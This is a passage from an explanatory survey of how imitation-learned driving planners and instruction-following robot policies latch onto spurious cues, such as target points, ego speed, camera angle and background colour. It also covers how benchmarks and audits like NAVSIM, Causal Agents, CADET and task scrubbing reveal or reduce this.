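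The researchers give two reasons. A single point doesn't specify a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so driving straight to it is a shortcut. The network also received the point in a small final component, where it had little chance to combine the point with the sensor data. They therefore removed this component and supplied the point earlier, together with the rest of the scene. They then gave the policy the previous, current and following points.

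| Change, in order | Driving score on Longest6 v2 | Driving score on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Expert limited to what the policy can observe | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Target point supplied earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

Longest6 v2 is a later version of the benchmark, so these scores are not comparable with the 69 above. With more training data, the final policy scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 8 points above the previous best.

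On Longest6 v2, the largest gain came from changing the expert. The original expert was a program with direct access to the simulator, so it could brake for pedestrians the policy's cameras couldn't see. An imitator can predict such braking only from something else that happens to be visible. Using such a spurious cue reduces training error, which is the structural conflict D'Amour and colleagues describe. Nguyen and colleagues made the expert ignore road users outside the camera view and drive more cautiously in poor visibility. The expert's own score stayed the same, but policies trained on it improved.

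Weakening the target-point shortcut also made cars leave their route more often, because they no longer steered back to the next point after an error.

Two newer studies suggest that part of the problem lies in the data and tests. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) used controlled experiments in CARLA and found that its planner learned shortcuts from overly predictable expert demonstrations, and that the obstacles varied too little for real scene understanding. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports a mismatch in how Bench2Drive's route planners choose the target points they supply. A policy that relies heavily on these points could therefore score higher or lower because of a detail of the test software. Aligning the route planners corrected the typical target point but not every one.

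### Wrong goal, wrong trigger or lost skill?

The target-point shortcut is the closest of the three cases to a wrong goal. The designers wanted the car to follow its lane along the route, but it behaved as if its goal were to reach the next point directly. Its final destination was still correct. It is also doubtful whether the policy had a goal at all. It steered for the point even when an obstacle was in the way, so the rule "turn towards the point" may describe it as well as any goal does.

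The imagined policy uses the wrong trigger for braking, the brake light, though it is able to brake and isn't trying to go anywhere else.

A wrong trigger again causes the inertia problem, in which the car gets stuck, since the same policy accelerates and steers once the car is moving. An engineer who mistook this for a lack of skill might add more recordings of ordinary driving, which made the problem worse in the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues. The planned path that broke down when the target point was behind the car is a clearer example of lost skill.

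In imitation learning, the distinction between capability and goal is less clear than in the games. The CoinRun agent had a reward that defined success, so researchers could say it was pursuing something else. A cloned driving policy learns only to match the expert's actions, which it may do almost perfectly on the recordings. A tester must decide what the expert was trying to do before saying that the policy has the wrong goal. The driving score is a poor substitute for that judgment, because a car that skilfully follows the wrong route and one that crashes halfway can receive the same score.

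A policy's skill may also depend on the cue. The policy with target points stayed on its route partly because it steered towards them, so a test of its lane keeping with accurate points nearby would partly measure the shortcut. Moving the points would test what the policy follows, but would also remove information it needs to drive well. A fair test would have to measure lane keeping with the points in several positions.

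### Recording where the driver looks

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually looks at the pedestrian and not at a light on the dashboard. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the driver's gaze as additional information for training. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and training penalizes the network when its strongest internal activity corresponds to other parts of the image. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

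The researchers tested gaze training in 15 Atari games, both in their ordinary versions and in versions that displayed the previous action on the screen. On average, it improved on plain behaviour cloning by 13.0% in the ordinary versions and by 27.1% with the action displayed. The larger gain suggests that gaze training reduces reliance on the cue, but it doesn't remove the problem. In DemonAttack, displaying the previous action reduced the plain policy's score from 733.9 to 263.2, and gaze training raised it only to 436.7.

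The researchers recorded 71 minutes of people completing ten CARLA tasks, chosen because causal confusion seemed likely in them. Training with gaze data improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting.

The method depends on people looking at what matters, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. It also isn't designed for cues that arise over time, such as the driver's previous action. It would probably do little for the inertia problem, because the misleading cue, speed, is measured separately from the image.

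### Penalizing inconsistent responses

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that if moving an irrelevant object doesn't change a robot's action in one situation, it shouldn't change the action in a similar one. The method requires no eye tracking or extra recordings.

Suppose a robot receives n numbers describing its situation and produces m numbers as its action, with n larger than m. The matrix J(s) describes how the action changes when each input changes slightly in situation s. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm calculates

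A(s) = J(s)ᵀ J(s)

and averages this matrix over a group of situations in which the policy responds to similar inputs. The eigenvalues of the average, λ₁ to λₙ in descending order, measure how strongly the policy responds to different combinations of input changes. In any one situation, the policy can respond to at most m independent combinations. If it ignores the same ones throughout the group, all the eigenvalues after the first m are zero. The training algorithm therefore penalizes their share of the total:

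penalty = (λₘ₊₁ + … + λₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

This differs from making the policy less sensitive to everything, which could also stop it from responding to its real target. In the researchers' simulations, that simpler approach often did worse than plain behaviour cloning.

One experiment resembles the lamp example. A simulated drone had to land at a target, but its input also contained the coordinates of a false target. During training, the horizontal positions of the two targets had a correlation of 0.9. When the researchers removed this correlation in the test, the penalty raised the landing success rate from 77.0% to 88.4% for a simple network and from 59.4% to 76.6% for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise. A landing counted as successful only if the drone came down close to the target, slowly and nearly level, so the success rate doesn't show how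 many failures were good landings in the wrong place.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, such as closing a coffee maker, with an apple, an orange and a banana nearby as distractions. The penalty raised average success from 18% to 57%. With no fruit nearby, the penalty made little difference (75% with it, 73% without), so most of the benefit came from ignoring distractions.

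Christie and colleagues report that the penalty made training about five times slower for a diffusion policy. They haven't tested it on camera images, so it hasn't been shown to help a car that drives by camera. The penalty also rewards consistency even when the policy is consistently wrong, so a drone that always flew to the false target could satisfy it perfectly. In the experiment, the recordings still favoured the real target, but only because the correlation was imperfect.

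## Do driving benchmarks reveal which cues a planner uses?

A driving benchmark often can't reveal which cues a planner uses, because planners that rely on different information can get similar scores. The best-known example comes from nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Researchers mostly use it for open-loop evaluation, in which the planner receives one moment of a recorded drive, predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and is scored against the recording. No car follows the plan, so a bad plan never changes what the planner sees next.

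### High scores without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner without cameras. Its only input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its path was on average 0.29 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner that also received this information. The planner without cameras had a slightly higher collision rate (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

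The collision check was also unreliable. It divided the road into squares half a metre wide, and at that resolution about 2% of the human drivers' own paths seemed to hit something. The command given to the planner also revealed part of the path it had to predict. By convention, the command was "turn left" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) left out the recent positions because a human driver had produced them. Their planner, Ego-MLP, received only the ego status, which covers the car's current motion and the navigation command. They compared it with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, and added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

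| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge crossed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

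On the two older measures, the camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP only when they also received the ego status. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing its current motion is usually right. Ego-MLP, which plans without camera images, did worse on the new measure, leaving the road more often than either camera-based planner with ego status.

These comparisons show that the benchmark didn't require cameras, but not whether VAD used its own. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. The researchers' description of its planning as largely unaffected is too strong, because collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore making some use of its cameras, even though the usual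 distance measure changed little.

The researchers also gave VAD false speeds. Halving the reported speed increased the distance from the human path to 3.19 m. This result is harder to interpret, because a good planner would also expect a car at half the speed to cover less ground. It shows that VAD depended on its speed reading, but not that VAD misused it.

Speed is a misleading cue when a planner uses it in place of whatever the driver was responding to. A driver who has seen a red light may already be slowing when the test begins, so the planner can predict further slowing without detecting the light. The car's deceleration is then the same kind of cue as the dashboard brake light in the earlier example of causal confusion.

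### Harder scenes and simulated outcomes

Later benchmarks tried to close this loophole. In the *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, a planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. This is still close to open-loop evaluation because the planner never reacts to the results of its actions. However, the score depends on what happens to the car in the simulation rather than on how closely it followed a human.

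The researchers also removed easy scenes. On the unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. They discarded scenes in which this rule scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22% and the humans 95%. The navigation command now came from the lane map, so it no longer revealed the human driver's path.

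For each scene, the score is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time margin from other vehicles.

Bench2Drive went further by using closed-loop evaluation, in which the plan changes what the planner sees next. It runs 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of situation. Knowing the car's own motion was no longer enough to do well on Bench2Drive or NAVSIM. The planner that Zhai and colleagues had built without cameras completed none of the Bench2Drive routes successfully. A similar network with only ego status scored 66.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, where the leading camera-based planners scored above 93.

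### Driving from memory

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, asked whether a planner could still score well without seeing the current traffic if it also knew the place. The researchers, who work at Bosch, started with DrivoR, a camera-based planner, and replaced its view of the road with records from other drives:

1. DrivoR's image network processed the camera images from the training drives. The researchers stored the resulting features, which are lists of numbers describing each scene, together with the car's position and heading.
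2. During a test, the planner received no images. It looked up as many as ten stored records from within 20 m of the car, with no more than one from each drive.
3. A small network compressed each record and added information about where it had been made relative to the car.
4. The planner used these records in place of current images. It also received the car's ego status, proposed several paths and chose the one it rated highest.

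The researchers trained the planner further to use the stored records. Most of these records came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they could show a crossing, a bend or a usually busy street, but not whether someone was on the crossing during the test scene.

The table compares this version with DrivoR using cameras and with a version that had only ego status. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the share of the cameras' advantage over ego status that memory preserved.

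| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither | Share of advantage preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 | 88% |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 91% |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 | 47% |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes routes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 42% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 102% |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 | 52% |
| RealEngine, safety tests | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 | None |

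NAVSIMv1 is the benchmark described above. NAVSIMv2 adds traffic that reacts to the car and a second stage with artificial images from nearby positions. HUGSIM and RealEngine are closed-loop simulators that create realistic images from recordings of real streets.

On both versions of NAVSIM, a planner that couldn't see the current traffic did almost as well as one that could. It did much worse on Bench2Drive, where it hit more pedestrians and ran more red lights. In RealEngine's safety tests, which insert extra road users into the scene, it did worse than even the version with neither cameras nor memory. Its memory of an open road may have led it to drive into someone who had not been there before, but this is speculative. There were only 21 such tests, so the order of the two lowest scores may not be reliable.

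### Why a short test leaves room for this

Little can go wrong in four seconds, and the NAVSIM score penalizes caution only slightly. A car that makes only 80% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect still scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, whereas a collision with another road user reduces the score to 0. The memory planner generally drove more cautiously than DrivoR with cameras, especially where dense traffic was likely. It lost some progress but caused few collisions.

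The initial ego status supplies much of the missing information. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the memory planner stopped at a red light or before a crossing it couldn't see. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began. The stored records showed a crossing ahead, and the planner continued the braking that a human driver had begun in response to the light, without detecting the light itself.

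Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, so this clue is missing. The routes are also much longer. Even those that the memory planner completed took 79 seconds on average, and the gap in collisions between memory and cameras widened the longer the planners drove.

RealEngine provides a cleaner comparison because it runs the same 14 scenes in open and closed loop. The memory planner scored about the same as the camera version in open loop, but about 16 points below it in closed loop. Both tests covered equally short time spans. After the first step in closed loop, however, the planner no longer received the human driver's speed and acceleration and had to continue from the results of its own driving.

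A long closed-loop test isn't enough by itself to reveal which cues a planner uses. HUGSIM runs lasted up to 56 seconds, but the version with memory still scored within about four points of the version with cameras. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because the 87 scenarios came from 12 mostly straight routes. The version with neither input scored only seven points below the one with cameras, so cameras added little to the score in any case.

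To test whether DrivoR had simply memorized the test streets during training, the researchers retrained the camera version without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIMv2. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorized streets are unlikely to explain its performance. They also replaced the stored records with a detailed map. The planner then scored 86.6 on NAVSIMv1, so road layout accounts for most, but not all, of the benefit of memory.

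The study shows that a planner can score about as well on the benchmark with stored records as with cameras, but this doesn't mean that camera-based planners ignore traffic. The memory planner learned to use the records because it had no better input, while DrivoR with cameras may reach a similar score by responding to other cars. In the RealEngine safety tests, DrivoR scored almost twice as high with cameras as with memory, which suggests that it does respond to some of the traffic on camera.

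### What open-loop and closed-loop scores can show

An open-loop score measures how well a plan fits a recording or, in NAVSIM, how the plan would turn out over a few seconds. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop evaluation can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes, and recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators.

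Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, shows that open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners differently. He wrote sixteen conventional planners that used the objects and road areas detected by UniAD, then tested them in open loop on nuScenes and in closed loop on HUGSIM. The planner closest to the human path on nuScenes, at 0.735 m, scored 34.9 on HUGSIM. The best of the sixteen on HUGSIM scored 41.8, though it was 0.871 m from the human path on nuScenes. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 on HUGSIM.

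Look's method also helps separate detection errors from planning errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 closed-loop runs. In 31 of these, the best conventional planner completed the route using the same detections, so UniAD had detected enough for a safe drive and its planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the comparison can't show whether the detections or the planning caused the crash.

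Closed-loop testing has become more common. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) reports results on NAVSIM and also on WorldEngine, a closed-loop test of 288 high-risk scenarios reconstructed from NAVSIM's recordings. The planner receives new images as it drives, and the surrounding traffic can repeat its recorded movements or react to the car.

Even a successful closed-loop drive doesn't show which cue the planner used. In one Bench2Drive situation, another vehicle joins the motorway from a slip road. The memory planner completed all five routes of this type without ever seeing that vehicle, because it had learned to slow down before every such junction. Someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that it had made room for the other vehicle. To find out which cue it used, a tester would have to change the traffic but keep the road the same.

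### Deleting road users that shouldn't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo made this kind of change to recorded scenes. They asked five people to watch each scene and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that affected how Waymo's vehicle drove. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it or was unsure about it. On average, only 13% of road users qualified.

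The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant ones and had several models predict the vehicle's path again. A model that relied on the right information should have made the same prediction. Each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured the average distance between the vehicle's actual path and the nearest proposal.

The effect of the deletions is easy to misread. For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or about 5%. But this small increase conceals larger changes in both directions, since the error fell in 43% of scenes. The researchers therefore also averaged the size of the change in each scene, whether the prediction got better or worse:

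average change = (1/n) × Σ |error after deletion − error before deletion|

For MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 m, or 37.5% of its original value. Across the models tested, the average change ranged from about 25% to 38%. These figures measure instability, counting both increases and decreases in error, so they don't mean that predictions became 25% to 38% worse. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight.

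The models did distinguish between relevant and irrelevant road users. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the average change across models was 0.145 m for relevant ones and 0.051 m for irrelevant ones. Deleting all the irrelevant road users increased the change to 0.131 m because there were many more of them.

Spurious cues are one possible reason. In some scenes, after the deletion, a model predicted a path that broke the rules of the road, although it still had a detailed map. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that it had been using other road users, such as parked cars, to work out where it could drive. But deleting most of the traffic also produces unusually empty scenes, and a model may do badly in them because it saw few during training. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and their experiment can't rule it out.

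Randomly removing some stationary road users during training helped with both problems. In one version of MultiPath++, it reduced the average change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and improved ordinary accuracy. Training on more data also reduced the instability.

These models only predict where the vehicle will go, without controlling it. A planner might react differently, and other parts of a real vehicle's software could correct a bad prediction. The study is still a more direct test of cues than a benchmark score, because it measures how predictions respond to a change that shouldn't matter.

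### Removing one object at a time

Human judgements are expensive, so *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a calculation. It audits a finished planner, without retraining it, by removing one detected object at a time from the planner's input and measuring how much the plan changes. The object's influence, I, is this change divided by the largest change that any object in the scene causes, so it lies between 0 and 1.

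Influence alone can't identify a spurious cue, because a pedestrian in the road should also have a strong influence. CADET therefore estimates whether each object could physically matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The term π measures how far the object, or its expected movement, overlaps the car's path, and τ rises as a collision becomes more imminent. The weight ω depends on the type of object and can be higher for pedestrians, for example. In its basic form, the suspicion score is

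suspicion = I × (1 − ρ)

CADET gives a high score to an object that strongly affects the plan but seems physically irrelevant. It sets the score to 0 whenever ρ is at least 0.6, and flags objects that score above 0.5. The full formula can also raise the score of an object whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain.

Real recordings don't come with a list of a planner's spurious cues, so Guo and colleagues first used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with built-in faults. The planner braked for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. CADET found 89% of the spurious cues, and 95% of the objects it flagged were spurious. These two figures combine into an F1 score of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the spurious cues, but only 34% of the flagged objects were spurious, giving an F1 of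 0.50.

The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a trained planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. Removing an object that CADET considered relevant changed the plan by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (0.5%). This is good evidence that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right objects.

Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant object at each moment changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. They take this as a sign that the planner sometimes relies heavily on spurious cues. But the comparison is uneven because it compares the largest of about 40 values with an average. Some of those 40 objects would probably have had a noticeable effect by chance, especially since removing an object gives the planner an input unlike those it trained on. A fairer comparison would use the largest effect from the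 same number of harmless changes.

When the researchers hid the flagged objects from SparseDrive, its distance from the human path rose slightly, from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. They conclude that this measure can't detect a change in what a planner relies on. But their own measure of stability also improved very little, from 0.887 to 0.896, so the planner's behaviour may not have changed enough for a strong test.

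The hand-written formula for ρ is a larger problem. For a child standing still on the kerb, both π and τ may be close to 0, so ρ will be close to 0 whatever weight the formula gives to pedestrians. A planner that sensibly slows down for the child could then appear to be following a spurious cue. Hiding the flagged object, as CADET proposes, would remove the child from the planner's input.

The formula can also miss a real fault. Suppose a planner has learned to enter a junction whenever the car in front does, regardless of the traffic light. The car in front lies directly in the planner's path, so ρ is high and CADET never flags it, even though the planner is responding to a relevant object in the wrong way.

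The artificial scenes couldn't reveal either problem clearly, because they defined relevance much as the formula does. Dangerous objects were in the car's path or moving towards it, while mailboxes and billboards were usually well to the side. The F1 of 0.92 therefore shows that CADET works well when its physical assumptions hold, but not how often they hold on real roads. The labels Roelofs and colleagues collected would be a more independent check, since people can recognize that a motionless child may be about to move.

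CADET also examines only objects that the planner has detected, so it wouldn't reveal that a planner depends too heavily on its own speed (the fault that Li and colleagues looked for in VAD) or steers for the next target point on its route.

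## Do robots that take instructions follow such cues?

Robots that take instructions do follow spurious cues. The clearest evidence comes from robot arms, which often carry out a familiar task competently when asked to do a different one. The evidence for mobile robots is less direct, because many agents that navigate by written instructions still fail for lack of skill.

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can already interpret pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots. The instruction should determine the goal, but a background colour or camera angle that accompanied one instruction in the recordings can become a spurious cue. The most direct test is to change the instruction, keep the scene the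 same and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

### Why a policy can do without its instruction

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAST* that people may ask a robot to go to a door only when one is visible. A policy can then infer the task from the image, ignore the words and still match the recordings.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, calculate how little such a policy loses in training. Let v be the camera view, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H measures average uncertainty, here in bits. The researchers assume that the view almost determines the instruction, so that only a small uncertainty ε remains:

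H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the view is known, has two equivalent expressions:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

Since H(ℓ | v, a) can't be negative, the first expression shows that this information is at most ε. Substituting that into the second gives

H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε

The left side is the lowest average training loss a policy can reach from images alone. On the right, H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest average loss it can reach from images and the instruction. Ignoring language therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by at most ε.

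Suppose 99 views in 100 each come with only one instruction, and the remaining view comes equally often with "turn left" and "turn right". The average uncertainty about the instruction, given the view, is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction would choose the wrong turn half the time in that one view, but its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits. This resembles the earlier theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a proxy goal persists because conflict cases are rare.

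Xu and colleagues argue that training tends towards a policy that ignores language because that solution is simpler. The bound doesn't prove that training will produce such a policy, and they assume a small ε without measuring it.

### A ground robot with more instructions per view

Glossop and colleagues try to make the instruction worth using. Their method creates alternative instructions for existing recordings of mobile robots:

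1. A program divides each recorded route into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the boundaries between movements, a vision-language model suggests what else the robot could have done there. If the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the suggestion might be to turn left towards a door.
3. A small policy, trained to follow only the simple commands, generates the matching movement.
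4. The VLA trains on the original and the invented continuations, so the same view now comes with several instructions and several actions.

If a view appears equally often with each of four simple commands, and each full instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction adds at least two bits of information about the action. A policy that ignores the instruction will therefore predict the action much less accurately.

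The researchers tested the resulting policy on a real ground robot with 27 instructions in three indoor and outdoor environments. They report that it succeeded twice as often as a VLA trained without the added data, an improvement they give as 27%. If that means percentage points, the success rate rose from roughly 27% to 54%.

Because the researchers collected no new recordings, this suggests that the original policy could drive but often didn't go where it was instructed to. However, the invented continuations also gave the policy more practice at turning, so better skill could explain part of the gain. A success rate can't separate the two explanations. To do that, the researchers would have to count how often the robot competently followed an instruction other than the one it was given.

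### Agents that can't reach either destination

Lee, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a count in *If, Then, Otherwise*. They gave simulated agents conditional instructions, such as to go to a stool if the kitchen contains a coffee table and otherwise to a light in the bathroom. An agent that always went to the stool would be navigating well but following the wrong instruction.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions for one agent, VLN-Zero, to name only the correct destination. If its main problem had been choosing the wrong branch, success should have risen sharply. It fell slightly in all four collections of indoor scenes:

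| Scenes | Success with the condition (%) | Success with only the correct destination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReplicaCAD | 28 | 22 |
| AI2-THOR | 47 | 46 |
| Gibson | 8 | 7 |
| Matterport3D | 19 | 16 |

This agent therefore probably failed mostly because it could not find or reach the destination. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that resolving the condition doubled performance. That figure comes from a comparison with a different agent, Open-Nav, on instructions with two chained conditions. In the comparison with VLN-Zero itself, the strictest success measure rose from 18.5% to 24.6% on those instructions but fell from 9.9% to 6.5% on instructions with three chained conditions.

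Their measure of branch choice also can't always distinguish an agent that travels straight to the wrong destination from one that gets stuck at the start. It gives an agent credit for each intermediate stop it reaches on the correct branch, so both can score zero. Recording arrivals at the wrong destination would separate them.

Some agents lack the more basic skill of choosing which way to go. *Structure over Reasoning* (2026) found that a small vision-language model used for navigation could judge whether a view looked like the goal, but did no better than chance when asked which direction continued a route. The researchers therefore ask the model only about single views and collect its answers on a map. When an agent guesses at every junction, its wrong turns come from this lack of skill and not from a wrong goal.

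### Robot arms that do the familiar task

Robot arms provide the closest physical evidence, although they don't navigate, because researchers can easily see which object an arm reaches for. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several vision-language-action models (VLAs) kept a high success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, even without instructions. When the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene, the arms could still grasp but often did the wrong task, and their grasps clustered around both the requested object and the one from training.

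Xu and colleagues report an even larger contrast for π₀, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. It succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO tests but in none of the LIBERO-PRO tests, which either swap the objects' positions or change the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. A policy that just repeated its trained movements would fail in both cases, so the result is consistent with that behavior, although a success rate alone doesn't show what the arm did.

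Their remedy, APT, trains the part of the policy that produces movements on images alone, then adds language. By the time language is added, the policy should already have learned what it can from images, so it can reduce its loss further only by using the words. The best version of APT averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 11% for π₀.₅, a successor to π₀. In some of its remaining failures, the arm headed for the right object but hit an obstacle.

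In a real-world test, Xu and colleagues told π₀.₅ to put some items in a box and close it, then put another object on a plate. It could do each job separately, but given both in one instruction, it tended to put everything in the box. It had kept its skill but applied the first half of the instruction to the second.

Making a policy rely more on words can create the opposite fault. LangForce, a method for strengthening the link between instructions and actions, scored 48% on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks when the instruction changed, but only 11% when the objects had moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a shortcut of this kind, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement or a move to a familiar location. A delivery robot with this fault, told to "go to the printer", might drive to where the printer used to be.

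### Camera positions that reveal the task

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces such faults to how researchers assemble robot data. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own scenes, cameras and tasks. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated test, three policies trained on the collection all consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

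In the researchers' formula, u is again the feature that matters, here the object's position, and v is the irrelevant one, here the camera position. If two equally large datasets share no values of u or v, but the two vary independently within each dataset, their normalized mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. With one object position and one camera position in each dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the object's position can be predicted exactly from the camera position. With four equally common values of each variable in each dataset, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. But the dataset a recording came from can still be identified from the camera position, and the datasets have to overlap to remove that clue.

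Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm controlled by π₀. In training, one object and its instruction always appeared with one camera position, and a second object and its instruction always appeared with another. They then swapped the pairings. They also trained one version of the model with recordings of a third object from both positions, and another with artificial images that showed each scene from the other position.

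| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object seen from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

If the first score is a share of trials, plain failures made up about 20% of trials with the original data, 25% with the third object and 30% with the artificial views. The improvement therefore came from the robot doing the right task more often, with no sign that it handled objects better.

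More variety can also make the problem worse. In simulation, the researchers raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on the exchanged pairings fell to zero for the policy they tested, because every task now had its own cue. They also used image editing to swap objects between scenes, which weakened the link between an object and its background.

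### The book on the white background

The bookshelf experiment described at the start comes from *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). In it, a white background often triggered a horizontal pull despite a book on top. To find the demonstrations responsible, the researchers ran the trained policy 25 times and marked each run as a success or failure. For every action in these runs, they estimated how much each demonstration had made that action more likely. A demonstration's score rose if it encouraged actions in successful runs and fell if it encouraged actions in failed ones. The lowest-scoring demonstrations were largely horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Retraining the policy on demonstrations selected by these scores raised its successes from 11 to 21 of 25 trials (44% to 84%).

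Such an audit can identify the wrong cue. An alternative method trained a classifier to distinguish successful from failed runs, and appears to have attributed the failures to the book on top, which was present when the robot failed, instead of to the background.

The robot could pull in both directions, so many of its failures were competent movements triggered by the wrong cue, like braking in response to the dashboard light. It had no instructions, so these failures didn't come from following a wrong one. All the tests used the white background, so the improvement doesn't show that the new policy ignores background colour altogether.

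### Removing the visual cue

*When Listening Becomes Easier*, from October 2026, counts wrong tasks separately from other failures. The researchers trained each VLA on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, then tested each instruction with the other task's angle. An attempt counted as the wrong task if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl. They repeated the tests after "task scrubbing", a change to training. The last column below is the remainder, calculated from the other two.

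| Model | Training | Success (%) | Wrong task (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73 | 0 | 27 |
| MiniVLA | Ordinary | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | Scrubbed | 26 | 0 | 74 |
| π₀ | Ordinary | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| π₀ | Scrubbed | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| π₀.₅ | Ordinary | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | Scrubbed | 28 | 28 | 44 |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA and π₀ both did badly, but SmolVLA failed without ever going for the wrong bowl, while π₀ almost always went for it. Both had trained on the same demonstrations, so the bound in *APT*, which depends only on the data, can't explain the difference. The researchers found that the underlying vision-language model and earlier training on robot actions both mattered.

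Task scrubbing adds a small classifier trained to predict the task from the image features. As the classifier improves, the training algorithm adjusts those features to make the task harder to predict. Because the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes the more reliable indicator of the task. The cue remains in the image, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still use it to identify the task.

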